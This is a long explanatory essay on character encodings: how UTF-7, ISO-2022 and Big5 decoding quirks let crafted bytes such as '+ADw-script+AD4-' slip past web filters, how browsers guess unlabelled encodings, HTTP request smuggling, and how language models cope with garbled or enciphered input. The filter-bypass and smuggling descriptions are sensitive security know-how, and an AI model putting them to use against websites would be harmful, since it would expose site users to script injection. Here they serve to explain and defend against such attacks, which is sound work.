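UTF-7 represents Unicode text using only ASCII bytes, for old mail systems that could carry nothing else. It writes non-ASCII characters as runs of letters and digits that start with a plus sign, and it can write ASCII punctuation the same way, such as `+ADw-` for `<`. A filter looking for `<` lets `+ADw-script+AD4-` through, but a browser that decodes the text as UTF-7 turns it into `<script>`.

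This was an established attack by 2006. In a reply on a W3C mailing list, Hoehrmann (2006) quotes Roy Fielding, a co-author of the HTTP standard, as saying that he had seen a number of exploits that combined UTF-7 with browsers that guess encodings, and that he had never seen UTF-7 used for anything legitimate except testing. A draft of HTML5, preserved in a Validator.nu bug report from March 2008, forbade browsers from supporting UTF-7 and three other encodings. The Encoding Standard has the same effect because it bans every encoding outside its own list.

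The label "utf-7" is not one of the six labels for the replacement encoding, although UTF-7 was an obvious candidate for refusal by the criterion used to reject HZ. Browsers treat the label as unknown and choose another encoding.

That is less risky than it would be for ISO-2022-KR. UTF-7's encoded runs contain only letters, digits, `+` and `/`, so a browser that reads the text as windows-1252 will find no angle bracket or quotation mark that a UTF-7 filter missed. Browsers removed a danger when they dropped UTF-7 but created one when they dropped ISO-2022-KR. A comment in Firefox's source code, available through Searchfox, reflects the same distinction. It describes the replacement encoding as a way to avoid an ASCII-compatible fallback for encodings that "would be dangerous to treat as ASCII-compatible".

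Sivonen still wanted to refuse many more labels, but some pages worked only because browsers ignored their labels. For example, if a page of plain English is labelled "utf-7", the browser ignores the label and displays the page correctly. If browsers refused the label, the reader would see only a single �. Van Kesteren (2013) had already warned WebKit's developers, in *Support fewer text encoding names, don't blindly enumerate everything from ICU*, that sites might rely on some labels not being supported.

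On 4 November 2014, the day after the standard added HZ to the refused encodings, van Kesteren asked Bell, Shin and Sivonen in *Introduce a replacement encoding* (2014) whether they were interested in adding more labels. Sivonen (2014) was interested. He admitted that the remaining problem came from web developers' ignorance, but wrote that "we do sometimes try to save people from themselves." However, he had no time to find out which pages would break. Two minutes later, van Kesteren retitled the proposal *Introduce additional labels for the replacement encoding* (2014) and marked it "blocked on implementer research".

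The research did not follow. Van Kesteren (2015) moved the proposal to a new issue tracker as a "defense-in-depth measure", hoping that a browser would experiment with it. In a separate discussion of UTF-7, van Kesteren (2016) again said the main difficulty was the missing research. Sivonen (2016) invited the developers of Blink, Chrome's engine, to try refusing "utf-7" and assess the breakage. On 23 October 2020, van Kesteren closed the general proposal (issue tracker record, 2020). Van Kesteren (2020) explained that the benefit was unclear "now that all browsers agree", but said he would still consider a concrete proposal in a new issue.

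The Encoding Standard still states that "investigation is ongoing" into further labels, but that sentence was already in the snapshot published by W3C (2015) and is now out of date. The HZ count could not have settled the question, because it measured how often people needed a decoder. For "utf-7", someone would have had to count the pages that depended on browsers having no decoder for it.

### One lost digit in gb18030

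Browsers support gb18030 itself, so its exemption concerns an error-handling rule. Some gb18030 characters take four bytes, and the second and fourth are ASCII digits. If a page contains 81 30 22, the 22 cannot be a third byte, so the decoder outputs � for the 81 and rereads the other two bytes as `0"`. But if the page ends after 81 30, the decoder outputs one � for both bytes, and the 0 is lost.

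The standard calls this "an unfortunate exception" and gives no reason. The loss seems avoidable, because the ISO-2022-JP decoder puts back a byte when the input ends in the middle of an escape sequence. But losing a digit does not harm the page's structure, and no text follows for the browser to misread.

### Why the Big5 rule protects one kind of server at another's expense

Nita's report about Big5 raised a harder problem, because any rule for invalid pairs leaves some sites exposed. Under the standard, the browser outputs � for the unassigned pair 83 5C and keeps the 5C as a backslash. Nita (2019) argued that a valid first byte followed by a valid second byte forms one unit, and that the browser should convert or replace the whole unit, not "convert half". In Nita's test, Java's Big5 decoder produced � and a backslash, while the widely used ICU library produced one character from the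 same two bytes.

Van Kesteren (2019) doubted that browser makers would want to change again now that most of them agreed, and suggested warning sites that still used old encodings. Nita replied that attackers would read the warning too. Sivonen was reluctant at first to make a special case for the backslash, and asked what software produced such pairs.

After studying the problem further, Sivonen (2019) concluded that the protections for two old server designs were in conflict. One design, which he associated with PHP, passes bytes through without converting them. The other, associated with Java, stores text as Unicode and converts it to Big5 on output. Both can send the browser 83 5C 22:

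| | Server that passes bytes through | Server that converts from Unicode |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker submits | the byte 83 and a quotation mark | a character that the server's table encodes as 83 5C |
| Server adds | a backslash, 5C, to make the quotation mark harmless | a closing quotation mark, 22 |
| Browser keeps the 5C as a backslash | the quotation mark stays harmless | the string runs past its end |
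| Browser replaces 83 5C as a unit | the string ends early, and the attacker's text can become code | the string ends correctly |

The standard's rule favours the first design. Sivonen came to think this was the wrong choice, because a server of the first design remains vulnerable anyway. An attacker can replace 83 with a byte such as A5. The pair A5 5C is a valid Big5 character, 功, so the browser consumes the backslash under either rule. The rule therefore blocks one of many versions of the attack, and leaves the second design with a weakness that browsers could fix. Sivonen proposed that Big5 decoders consume the second byte after any first byte from 81 to 86, a range in which the standard's table has no characters. Shift_JIS probably needed no such change.

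Sivonen (2020) still favoured the change for Big5, but the standard has not adopted it. Skovoroda (2025) reported to WebKit in December, in *Big5 decoder doesn't recover to emit ASCII after an invalid leading byte*, that Safari's engine turned the bytes 81 40 into a lone �. Chrome and Firefox correctly gave � followed by `@`. Sivonen's proposal would have allowed Safari's output for that pair.

### Pressure to drop ISO-2022-JP

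ISO-2022-JP is exempt because web pages use it, so the case for the exemption weakens as use declines. In 2022 someone proposed in Chromium's bug tracker that browsers "seriously consider dropping" it, since most pages were in UTF-8 and few of the others used an encoding with escape sequences. A Japanese engineer objected on blog.8-p.info. The engineer expected Google's figures to show almost no current use, but pointed out that a fair number of older Japanese pages, including copies in the Wayback Machine, would become unreadable. The engineer thought it unreasonable to make journalists save such pages and run them through a conversion tool, and acknowledged not having managed to count the pages yet.

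Lindenberg's similar objection about old mail archives did not stop browsers from dropping ISO-2022-KR, but web pages had hardly ever used that encoding. Browser makers have so far withdrawn support only where they had evidence that almost nobody would notice. For example, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Chrome Platform Status, 2025) proposed that Chrome stop guessing ISO-2022-JP on unlabelled pages. Pages that declare the encoding remain readable.

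## What do browsers do when the encoding really is unknown?

Browsers refuse a page labelled "iso-2022-kr", but when a page has no usable label, they guess its encoding. They work through a series of clues and, if none of them gives an answer, use a default. Chrome's proposal to stop guessing ISO-2022-JP was a proposal to change this process.

### The order of evidence

The WHATWG HTML Standard lists the clues in order, and the browser uses the first one that gives it an encoding.

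| Clue | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Byte order mark at the start of the page | certain |
| Encoding the user has chosen by hand (optional) | certain |
| Label in the HTTP header, which the server sends ahead of the page | certain |
| Label in a `<meta>` tag, normally within the first 1,024 bytes | tentative |
| For a page in a frame, the encoding of the surrounding page from the same site | tentative |
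| Earlier knowledge, for instance from the last visit | tentative |
| Detection from the bytes themselves (optional) | tentative |
| Default | tentative |

"Certain" means the browser stops looking for an encoding, even if the label is wrong. With a tentative encoding, the browser begins to read the page and can start again if it finds a different encoding declared there, this time using the declared one.

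Browsers ignore encoding labels they don't recognize. If the HTTP header contains an unknown label such as "iso2022kr", the browser goes on to check the `<meta>` tag, but it stops searching if the header contains "iso-2022-kr", which it recognizes. If a `<meta>` tag names UTF-16, the browser uses UTF-8 instead, because it could not have read the tag as ASCII bytes if the page had really been in UTF-16.

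The browser always ends up with an encoding, because the last step of its search supplies a default. The standard suggests defaults based on the user's language, such as windows-1251 for Russian, Shift_JIS for Japanese and windows-1252 for any language not on its list. It suggests UTF-8 only for controlled settings, such as new networks.

The standard generally discourages detection for pages that come over the network, because different browsers would guess differently and because an HTML page tends to begin with a lot of markup, which is nearly all ASCII and reveals little about the text's encoding. The standard also does not define how detection should work. Kokatsu (2025), in *Regarding removal of auto-detection of ISO-2022-JP charset in HTML*, asked fellow Chrome developers which specification defined it, and they replied that none did.

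### Three bytes with several valid readings

Suppose that an old Russian page has no label and contains the bytes CD C9 D2, followed by a space. In KOI8-R, an encoding once common on Russian Unix systems, they spell мир, "peace" or "world". Other encodings give other results:

| Encoding | Reading of CD C9 D2 |
|---|---|
| UTF-8 | invalid, because C9 cannot follow CD |
| windows-1253 (Greek) | ΝΙ, then a byte with no character assigned to it |
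| EUC-KR (Korean) or GBK (Chinese) | one two-byte character, then an invalid pair |
| Shift_JIS | ﾍﾉﾒ, three half-width katakana |
| windows-1252 | ÍÉÒ |
| windows-1251 (Cyrillic) | НЙТ |
| KOI8-R | мир |

The last four readings are all valid. The KOI8-R decoder can never report an error, because the encoding assigns a character to every byte. The browser also can't rule out НЙТ just because it isn't a Russian word, since it might be an abbreviation. A browser that refused text only when decoding failed would therefore accept any of the four, even though three are wrong.

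The same bytes on a page can be read as мир or НЙТ, and a browser can only choose between them by likelihood. The letter pairs ми and ир are common in Russian, whereas нй is very rare. A browser that skips detection and relies on the user's language will get this page wrong for almost everyone, showing НЙТ to a Russian reader and ÍÉÒ to an English one.

### How Firefox's detector chooses

When the encoding is unknown, Firefox guesses it with chardetng, a detector by Henri Sivonen that first appeared in Firefox 73. According to the *chardetng* page on Docs.rs, it rules out encodings where it can and scores only those that remain.

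To rule out Chinese, Japanese and Korean encodings, chardetng runs the decoders that Firefox already contains. A single error eliminates an encoding, and longer text is less likely to be valid in one of these encodings by accident. A single unassigned byte also eliminates a single-byte encoding. In the example, these rules eliminate EUC-KR, GBK and windows-1253. Shift_JIS produces no error, but chardetng also rejects an encoding if the first non-ASCII character would be half-width katakana.

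To score single-byte encodings, Sivonen counted how often each pair of neighbouring characters occurred in Wikipedia articles in the relevant languages, and converted the counts into scores from 0 to 254. Pairs that never occurred got a special mark that carries a heavy penalty. Pairs of two ASCII characters don't affect the score, so the detector ignores HTML tags without parsing them.

Other rules reflect how people write. The detector penalises a capital letter after a small one, and a Latin letter next to a Cyrillic or Greek one. In Latin encodings it also gives a small penalty for three accented letters in a row, as in ÍÉÒ, and a much larger one for four. НЙТ loses points for its letter pairs, so мир should score highest. The detector would report the encoding as KOI8-U, a Ukrainian relative of KOI8-R, because it does not try to tell the two apart. They differ only in a few bytes, which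 stand for letters in KOI8-U and box-drawing symbols in KOI8-R.

Some of the detector's rules came from errors found in testing. In "Rock ’n Roll", the bytes for the curly apostrophe and the n after it also form a valid Japanese character, so the detector could read the phrase as "Rock 地 Roll". Sivonen changed the scoring so that a character with such an ambiguous first byte counts only if another Chinese, Japanese or Korean character follows it.

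Detectors don't consider the encodings that browsers refuse, so detection never leads to the replacement decoder. This leaves a gap in the protection. If a site sends Taylor's comment on an ISO-2022-KR page without a label, every byte is in the ASCII range, so the detector has no non-ASCII bytes to analyze. Firefox then falls back to an ASCII-compatible encoding and finds the `<script>` tag.

### Fear of losing users to Chrome

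Mozilla had wanted Firefox to guess encodings less. Firefox once had a detector called "Universal", but it was incomplete, had known bugs and was off by default for most users. Sivonen requested the removal of most of it in 2013. Firefox instead chose a default encoding based on the language of its interface, and later on the page's top-level domain, the last part of its domain name, such as .ru. This didn't help with .com, which is used for pages in many languages.

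Google then added a detector to Chrome, apparently one it had developed for Search and Gmail, so that it could remove the menu for choosing an encoding by hand. It did not first discuss the change with the standards groups. Some unlabelled pages were now readable in Chrome but not in Firefox. When Microsoft decided to base its Edge browser on Chrome's code, Sivonen gave up hope that browsers would agree to detect less. In *Autodetect legacy encoding on unlabeled pages*, Sivonen wrote of being worried "that we might lose users" to browsers built on Chromium.

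Sivonen acknowledged at the time that the evidence for this was thin. People used Firefox's encoding menu in 0.00026% of sessions in Germany and Spain, 0.012% in Japan and 0.023% in Macau. Macau's rate was about 85 times Germany's, but still less than one session in 4,000. These counts leave out anyone who opened the page in Chrome instead of searching for the menu. Sivonen guessed that there were several such people for every one who used the menu, but he had no way to count them. Masatoshi Kimura, who had asked for ISO-2022-KR to be removed from the standard, supported the new detector because Firefox users had to select Chinese by hand, while Chrome recognised it automatically.

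Apple has come under less pressure. Safari guesses less than the other two, and every browser on an iPhone used Apple's engine at the time, so switching browsers there did not help. One participant in a WebKit discussion (2022) wrote that the lack of bug reports, among other signs, suggested no significant effect on customers. That is weak evidence, because many people who meet an unreadable page will leave without reporting it. A few days later another participant listed three old pages that Safari garbled. Firefox decoded all three correctly, and Chrome decoded two.

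### How often the guess is right

To compare chardetng with Chrome's detector, Sivonen converted Wikipedia titles and articles into old encodings and checked whether the encoding each detector chose would decode them correctly. The titles show how the detectors handle short text. A selection of the results:

| Language and encoding | Titles, Firefox | Titles, Chrome | Articles, Firefox | Articles, Chrome |
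|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, KOI8-U | 98% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Russian, windows-1251 | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Simplified Chinese, GBK | 88% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Lithuanian, windows-1257 | 48% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| Vietnamese, windows-1258 | 93% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

On whole articles, chardetng fell below 98% accuracy for 8 combinations of language and encoding, and Chrome's detector did so for 29. For most languages that use windows-1251 or windows-1252, chardetng needed only about 20 non-ASCII bytes to match its accuracy on whole articles. The three bytes in the мир example are far too few for a guess that reliable.

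Sivonen conceded that the comparison favours chardetng, because its scores came from the same Wikipedia text. Text converted from Wikipedia also lacks the faults of real old pages. For example, one character from an extended version of Big5, like those in Nita's report, could make chardetng reject Big5 for the entire page. Version 0.1.11 handles some of these extensions better.

Usage data from real browsing gave an indirect check. Sivonen, in *A Look at Encoding Detection and Encoding Menu Telemetry from Firefox 86*, examined what had determined the encoding of a page when a user opened the menu to change it:

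| Situation | Share of menu use |
|---|---|
| The server or page had declared an encoding | 39.0% |
| The page was in UTF-8 but had no label | 30.0% |
| The user had already chosen an encoding by hand | 8.7% |
| The detector had possibly guessed wrong | 7.3% |
| The page had no label and was entirely ASCII | 6.7% |
| Domains with separate rules (.jp, .in and .lk), or errors in the count | 8.3% |

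Possible detector errors accounted for about as much menu use as pages containing only ASCII, where changing the encoding usually has no effect. Sivonen took this as a sign that the detector was "probably pretty good". Pages with declared encodings accounted for about five times as much menu use. Some of those users may have misjudged the cause, but in 17.2% of all cases the label was "utf-8" and the page contained bytes that are invalid in UTF-8. The browser treats a label in the HTTP header as certain, but that label can be wrong for every old page on a server.

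Menu use in Ukraine had risen by at least 67% since Firefox 71, the last version in the comparison without chardetng, even though chardetng had scored 100% on Ukrainian articles. In most other places, menu use had probably fallen. Sivonen could not explain the rise, but chardetng may not have caused it, because menu use in Ukraine had already varied a good deal between versions.

Firefox guesses the encoding once from the first 1,024 bytes and again when the whole page has arrived, and reloads the page if the two guesses differ. Among HTML pages in encodings other than UTF-8, the two guesses matched in about 93% of cases, although both could be wrong. The main exception was Egypt, where they often differed, probably because Firefox's detector, chardetng, needs more text to recognise the Arabic encoding windows-1256.

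### Why browsers do not guess UTF-8

UTF-8 is the easiest encoding to recognise, because text in another encoding almost never forms valid UTF-8 by accident. Firefox checks for it, but if an unlabelled page from the web turns out to be UTF-8, Firefox deliberately decodes it as another encoding. On a .com site it uses windows-1252, which turns the six UTF-8 bytes of мир into Ð¼Ð¸Ñ€. Chrome does not guess UTF-8 for web pages either.

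Browsers don't detect unlabeled UTF-8 mainly because of the effect on authors. Sivonen, in *Why Supporting Unlabeled UTF-8 in HTML on the Web Would Be Problematic*, expects that many would stop declaring UTF-8 if their pages seemed to work without the label. Those pages would then break wherever detection failed. Without detection, an author sees garbled text while writing the page and adds the label. This matters less for older encodings, because hardly anyone writes new pages in them.

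Sivonen had used the same argument in *Remove UTF-8 as a possible Japanese encoding detection outcome* to narrow Firefox's older Japanese detector. Mozilla also applied it to Firefox's settings. When users could still choose the fallback encoding, the browser ignored UTF-8 as a choice, so that nobody would write pages that worked on their own computer but were "broken for everyone else".

Detection would be reliable enough if the browser could see the whole page first, but pages arrive in pieces and readers expect to see the beginning at once. If the browser waited for a non-ASCII character, a page of plain English would stay blank until the last byte arrived, and some pages are designed never to finish loading. Guessing from the first 1,024 bytes can fail because they may contain only scripts and links to icons, and even a German page's title may have no umlaut. The browser could guess first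 and reload later, but the page's scripts might then run again and repeat a request to a server.

Sivonen worked out a better design, in which the browser passes ASCII through and postpones the decision until other bytes appear. However, scripts and stylesheets can inherit the page's encoding, so they would need their own detection. Sivonen did not think that saving page authors from declaring an encoding justified the complexity. Firefox does detect UTF-8 in files on the user's own disk, which are finite and load quickly.

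Servo, a smaller browser engine, also uses chardetng, but its *encoding.rs* allows the detector to choose UTF-8. Servo decides after 1,024 bytes or one second, even though the first non-ASCII character may come later. Sivonen had ruled out time limits for this purpose because the same page could then display differently on a slow connection.

Firefox's policy leaves readers to correct the encoding themselves. Unlabelled UTF-8 was the most common reason for using the menu, and in mainland China it accounted for 56.8% of menu use. Firefox can identify the encoding in these cases but does not apply it, so that authors will keep labelling their pages.

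### From a menu to a repair command

The menu let readers correct a page themselves, but few knew which encoding to choose. Sivonen (2014), in *Character Encoding Menu in 2014*, described a version with no submenus and far fewer entries than before. Sivonen (2021), in *Text Encoding Menu in 2021*, called the menu "almost unused" and doubted that it needed any item except "Automatic", which ran chardetng in Firefox 86. The usage data supported this doubt. In 8.7% of cases, people were replacing an encoding they had already chosen by hand, presumably because it had not worked.

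Firefox 91 replaced the menu with a single command, "Repair Text Encoding". As Sivonen explains, the command runs chardetng, allows UTF-8 as a result, and ignores the top-level domain. It can also override a wrong label. A typical case is a university server set to declare UTF-8 for everything, including old pages written in another encoding. The reader no longer has to identify the encoding and only has to notice that the text looks wrong, which a person can usually do at a glance but the browser cannot do reliably.

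Google had removed the encoding menu from Chrome entirely, and another part of the company later published a support article suggesting other browsers for people who needed it. Mozilla kept a command mainly because Japanese users complained quickly whenever something in this area broke. They also used the menu the most in the data.

Even this correction has limits for security reasons. Kimura had argued in *Remove ISO-2022-JP from the browser charset menu* that users should not be able to select ISO-2022-JP, because attackers could exploit the choice for cross-site scripting. Sivonen's first plan for the single command excluded ISO-2022-JP pages mislabeled as UTF-8, so those pages stay unreadable.

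### Dropping ISO-2022-JP from the candidates

Chrome and Firefox nevertheless continued to detect ISO-2022-JP automatically on unlabelled pages. Detectors need a fair amount of text to identify most encodings, but a single escape sequence was usually enough for this one. In 2024 the software security company Sonar showed that if a site sent pages without a label and let visitors add text to them, an attacker could plant an escape sequence and make the browser read the whole page as ISO-2022-JP. The browser would then read some of the site's own bytes differently from how the site intended, so the site's filter no longer protected it.

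Hickson had described the same kind of attack in 2009. Sonar considered the missing label the actual vulnerability, but found that detection greatly increased its impact. Sonar asked browser makers to stop detecting at least ISO-2022-JP.

Kokatsu took up the request at Chrome. The April 2025 proposal on Chrome Platform Status reported that Chrome detected ISO-2022-JP in about one in 50 million page loads. Mike Taylor, one of the reviewers, checked the eight sites in the usage data and found that the change would seriously affect only two. One was a personal site, and the other mentioned Netscape Navigator, a 1990s browser. The remaining six were blank, redirected visitors, or worked in Safari, which does not detect ISO-2022-JP.

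Kokatsu wrote to the two sites and planned to wait two weeks for an answer. Kent Tamura, another reviewer, asked for one or two releases with a warning before the removal, because the change would be critical for the sites it affected. Kokatsu agreed to two. Chrome (2025) listed the removal in the notes for version 139, released on 5 August 2025.

Mozilla's position on the change was positive, and chardetng 1.0.0 lets a program exclude ISO-2022-JP from detection. The browser makers' shared tests, WPT, have also changed. The WPT test *ja ISO-2022-JP*, a copy of which is in Firefox's source code, loads an unlabelled page with a Japanese sentence and passes only if the browser treats the page as windows-1252. The sentence then appears as Latin letters and punctuation beginning `$B$3$l$O`.

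Browsers therefore still guess the encoding of unlabelled pages, but their makers chose to remove ISO-2022-JP, a dangerous candidate, from the options. Pages that declare ISO-2022-JP are unaffected. Dropping the encoding had been the unsafe option for ISO-2022-KR, and the risk Taylor described exists here too. But a site is exposed only if it uses ISO-2022-JP, accepts text from visitors and sends no label, and at one page load in 50 million, there can be very few such sites. Sonar's attack, by contrast, worked against unlabelled sites that had never used ISO-2022-JP.

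If browsers refused unlabelled pages containing an escape sequence and showed a single � instead, anyone able to post a comment could blank the page for every other reader. The replacement decoder avoids this problem because it is triggered by the site's encoding label, which commenters do not normally control.

### Standards that reject

XML, a general format for structured data, takes the opposite approach to unknown encodings. Under the XML 1.0 specification, a document with no byte order mark, encoding declaration or outside label must be in UTF-8. If a document contains bytes that are invalid in its encoding, or if the program doesn't support the encoding, the program must report a fatal error and stop passing on the content in the normal way. An unlabelled file containing the bytes CD C9 D2 would therefore produce an error instead of a guess. XML could impose this rule because it was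 new in 1998 and had no old documents to support.

W3C tried to bring the same strictness to web pages with XHTML, a version of HTML written in XML, which it published in 2000. A browser that parsed a page as XHTML had to stop at the first unclosed tag or invalid byte. Firefox then showed an error message instead of the page. Most people who wrote XHTML served it labeled as ordinary HTML, so browsers applied their tolerant rules and nobody noticed the mistakes. W3C ended work on the next version, XHTML 2, in 2009.

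This failure was partly due to Internet Explorer, which could not display pages sent as XHTML until version 9, in 2011, so authors who wanted to reach most readers had to label their pages as HTML. Strict parsing also failed without that obstacle. Before Netscape 6 came out in 2000, its engine had a stricter mode for some HTML pages, and its developers quickly found that existing pages did not work with it. Leanpub's *Introduction*, a chapter on the history of HTML parsing, says web content was "overwhelmingly erroneous" and relied on browsers to handle the errors.

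The HTML Standard specifies what a browser must do with every faulty page, so that different browsers repair the same mistake in the same way, though it also allows a browser to stop at the first error. It has no such common rules for detecting encodings, so Chrome, Firefox and Safari can give three different results for the same unlabelled page.

HTTP/1.1, the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange messages, rejects some ambiguous input. A message can include its length in bytes, in a Content-Length field, or arrive in chunks with a marker at the end. If it appears to do both, two servers on its route may place its end at different points. An attacker can exploit this to hide a second request inside the first, which is called request smuggling. As with Taylor's nine bytes, the danger is that two programs read the same bytes differently.

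RFC 9112, the 2022 specification by Roy Fielding, Mark Nottingham and Julian Reschke, sets different rules for two kinds of conflict. If a request contains two different Content-Length values, the server must return an error and close the connection. If it contains both a Content-Length and chunks, the server may either reject it or follow the chunks alone, but must then close the connection. The second rule allows the server to use a fixed interpretation, and closing the connection limits the damage if another server has chosen a different one.

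Rejection does less harm here than it would on an old web page. Software that follows the specification doesn't send conflicting lengths, so few honest users see the error. When they do, the sending program receives an error code, and its developers can correct the fault.

In RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023), Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue against the old internet engineering maxim that a program should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. They argue that if receivers silently accept a mistake, the people who made it never find out, other programs come to depend on it, and every new program must then accept it too in order to work. They recommend that programs report faults clearly and that people keep maintaining the specifications, including the rules for handling errors.

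The history of unlabelled pages supports much of this. According to Sivonen, early browsers assumed the usual encoding of their users' country, so page authors could leave out the label and see nothing wrong. Authors kept omitting labels after they were introduced, and Mozilla eventually had to write a detector for those pages. Firefox does not guess UTF-8, which follows the same reasoning as RFC 9413 because it makes the fault visible to the page's author, the only person who can correct it. However, Firefox shows garbled text instead of an error.

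The remedy works only if someone still maintains the page. Sivonen assumes that nobody will add labels to most old pages, however badly browsers display them. An error message would reach only the reader, who can't change the page, whereas a detector can often make it legible.

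## What counts as undecodable input for a language model, and what do models do with it?

A browser has the page's original bytes, so it can decode them again if it guessed the wrong encoding. A language model usually can't, because it receives text that another program has already decoded. If that program chose the wrong encoding, the resulting errors are in the text the model receives.

### From bytes to tokens

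When someone attaches a text file to a chat, the file goes through three steps:

1. The chat application decodes the bytes into characters. It may follow a label, guess the encoding or assume UTF-8.
2. A tokeniser splits the characters into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character.
3. The model receives the tokens as a list of numbers and generates its answer one token at a time.

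Only the first step, in which the application decodes the file, uses the file's own bytes. Many tokenisers also work with bytes, but these are the UTF-8 bytes of the decoded characters, so if the application has already replaced a letter with �, the tokeniser encodes the �. A model that can run programs and access the file may get around this by printing the bytes in hexadecimal and trying one decoder after another.

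Tokens also obscure spelling. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and two other assistants did no better. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. The tokens made the task harder but preserved the letters, whereas an application that replaces a letter with � removes it from the input.

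Software also turns scans and recordings into tokens, and part of the input can be lost in the process. Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts recordings, processes only the first 30 seconds, so it cannot find an answer that comes later, however clear the recording. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) therefore trimmed every recording in its tests to 30 seconds.

### Two ways to misread an é

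UTF-8 stores é as two bytes, C3 A9, and windows-1252 stores it as one, E9. An application can confuse the two encodings in either direction:

| Encoding of the file | Bytes of "café" | Application decodes as | Model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | windows-1252 | cafÃ© |
| windows-1252 | 63 61 66 E9 | UTF-8 | caf� |

The first mistake, decoding UTF-8 as windows-1252, looks worse but is easy to undo. The WHATWG's version of windows-1252 maps every byte to a different character, so no information is lost. Encoding "Ã©" as windows-1252 gives C3 A9 again, which a UTF-8 decoder turns into é. A program can repair a whole document this way without interpreting the text, provided that the text hasn't changed since it was wrongly decoded. For example, à is C3 A0 in UTF-8, and A0 is a non-breaking space in windows-1252. If an editor replaces that with an ordinary space, the bytes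 become C3 20, which is not valid UTF-8.

The second mistake destroys information. In UTF-8, the byte E9 starts a three-byte character. When no suitable byte follows, the decoder writes �. It would do the same for E8 and EA, which are è and ê in windows-1252, so the reader can't tell from the � which letter the file contained.

A model may still restore "caf�", because only one common French word fits. But this is a guess from context, and sometimes there isn't enough context. The French words *pêcheur* (fisherman) and *pécheur* (sinner) both become "p�cheur" when the wrong decoder is used. In a story about a harbour, the word probably means "fisherman", but a heading consisting of that one word could mean either. The two words have different bytes in the original file, so anyone who still has it can recover the right one by decoding it correctly.

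### Four cases

"Undecodable" can describe several situations that call for different responses. Input is in a *known format that can be decoded* if the reader knows the rule for reading it and the rule works. It is in a *known format that policy rejects* if the rule would work but someone has decided not to apply it. It has *several plausible readings* if more than one makes sense and the input alone is not enough to tell which is right. It has *no recoverable reading* if the reader cannot recover the content with anything available.

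| Case | Text | Cipher | Scan | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known format that can be decoded | "cafÃ©" | a message in Morse code | a sharp printed page | clear speech |
| Known format that policy rejects | a web page labelled "iso-2022-kr" | an encrypted attachment, at a firm that bans them even when the recipient has the password | a readable passport scan, sent to a service that refuses identity documents | a clear recording of a meeting that staff may not upload |
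| Several plausible readings | "p�cheur" as a heading | a three-letter word in a simple substitution cipher | a handwritten digit that could be 1 or 7 | "fifteen" or "fifty" on a bad line |
| No recoverable reading | a name in which every letter has become � | a securely encrypted message without the key | a page that the scanner captured as solid black | static |

The replacement decoder deals only with known formats that policy rejects. The bytes CD C9 D2 are a different case because they have several plausible readings, such as мир and НЙТ. The same input can fall into different cases depending on its label. Browsers reject Taylor's nine bytes by policy if the page is labeled "iso-2022-kr", but without a label the bytes have at least two plausible readings.

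Whether input can be read may depend on the reader. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a related distinction between uncertainty in the data and gaps in the model as reasons a particular model cannot answer a question. Most benchmarks instead sort unanswerable questions by type, and the type is the same for every model. A recording of static has no words for anyone to recover, but one model may be able to read an old cipher that another cannot.

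### Ciphers and old handwriting

Models can now read some texts that people had failed to decipher for centuries. In autumn 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period.

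The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that Church supplied a single low-resolution scan of a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal. The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, tasks that usually need different specialists.

Church spent some evenings going over the result and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Tomokiyo told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September. Some of them used models from Anthropic.

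A long solution is fairly easy to check because a wrong key might produce a few French words but is unlikely to produce two dozen lines of sensible French about troops. This check doesn't work for short ciphers. If each letter stands for another, QXJ could be "cat", "dog" or any other three-letter word without a repeated letter, and even a skilled codebreaker couldn't tell which. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to work with.

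These successes don't show how often models propose wrong solutions. Neither article counts failed attempts, and people are more likely to publish a solution that works.

Modern encryption aims to remove the patterns that make old ciphers solvable, so that without the key nobody can tell the true message from a false one better than by chance. Kalai and colleagues use such a cipher to explain why a model might make up a decryption rather than give none. Their model is trained on error-free examples that pair every coded message with its correct decryption. It learns to answer with a decryption but has no way to find the right one.

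The proof compares producing answers with judging them. Suppose the model had to sort proposed answers into valid and invalid, half of each. Kalai and colleagues show that its rate of wrong answers is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting. With a secure cipher, sorting is no better than tossing a coin, so its error rate is about one half, and almost every decryption the model produces must be wrong. The probability of a wrong decryption is at least

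1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

Here |M| is the number of possible messages, β measures how much better than chance the model can recognise a true decryption, and δ measures how much its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. With a million possible messages and both β and δ close to zero, the model would be wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

The result applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Further training can change their behaviour. According to the paper, a simple program could avoid all such errors by answering a fixed set of questions and responding "I don't know" to everything else.

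Misreading old handwriting is a more ordinary kind of error. AFP also describes e-NDP, a project that trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 Latin pages from the medieval archives of Notre-Dame in Paris. The system recognises between 88% and 94% of characters. If errors were random, it would get every letter of a six-letter word right about 46% of the time at the lower rate and 69% at the higher.

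A wrong letter in such a transcript looks like any other, unlike a �, which marks where decoding failed. These unmarked errors may not matter much for searching thousands of pages. The project has already uncovered details of the cathedral's building work and its care of abandoned children, and its leader, the historian Julie Claustre, estimates that transcribing the pages by hand would have taken decades. But a historian who wants to quote a line still has to check it against the page.

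### Transcripts of speech that nobody spoke

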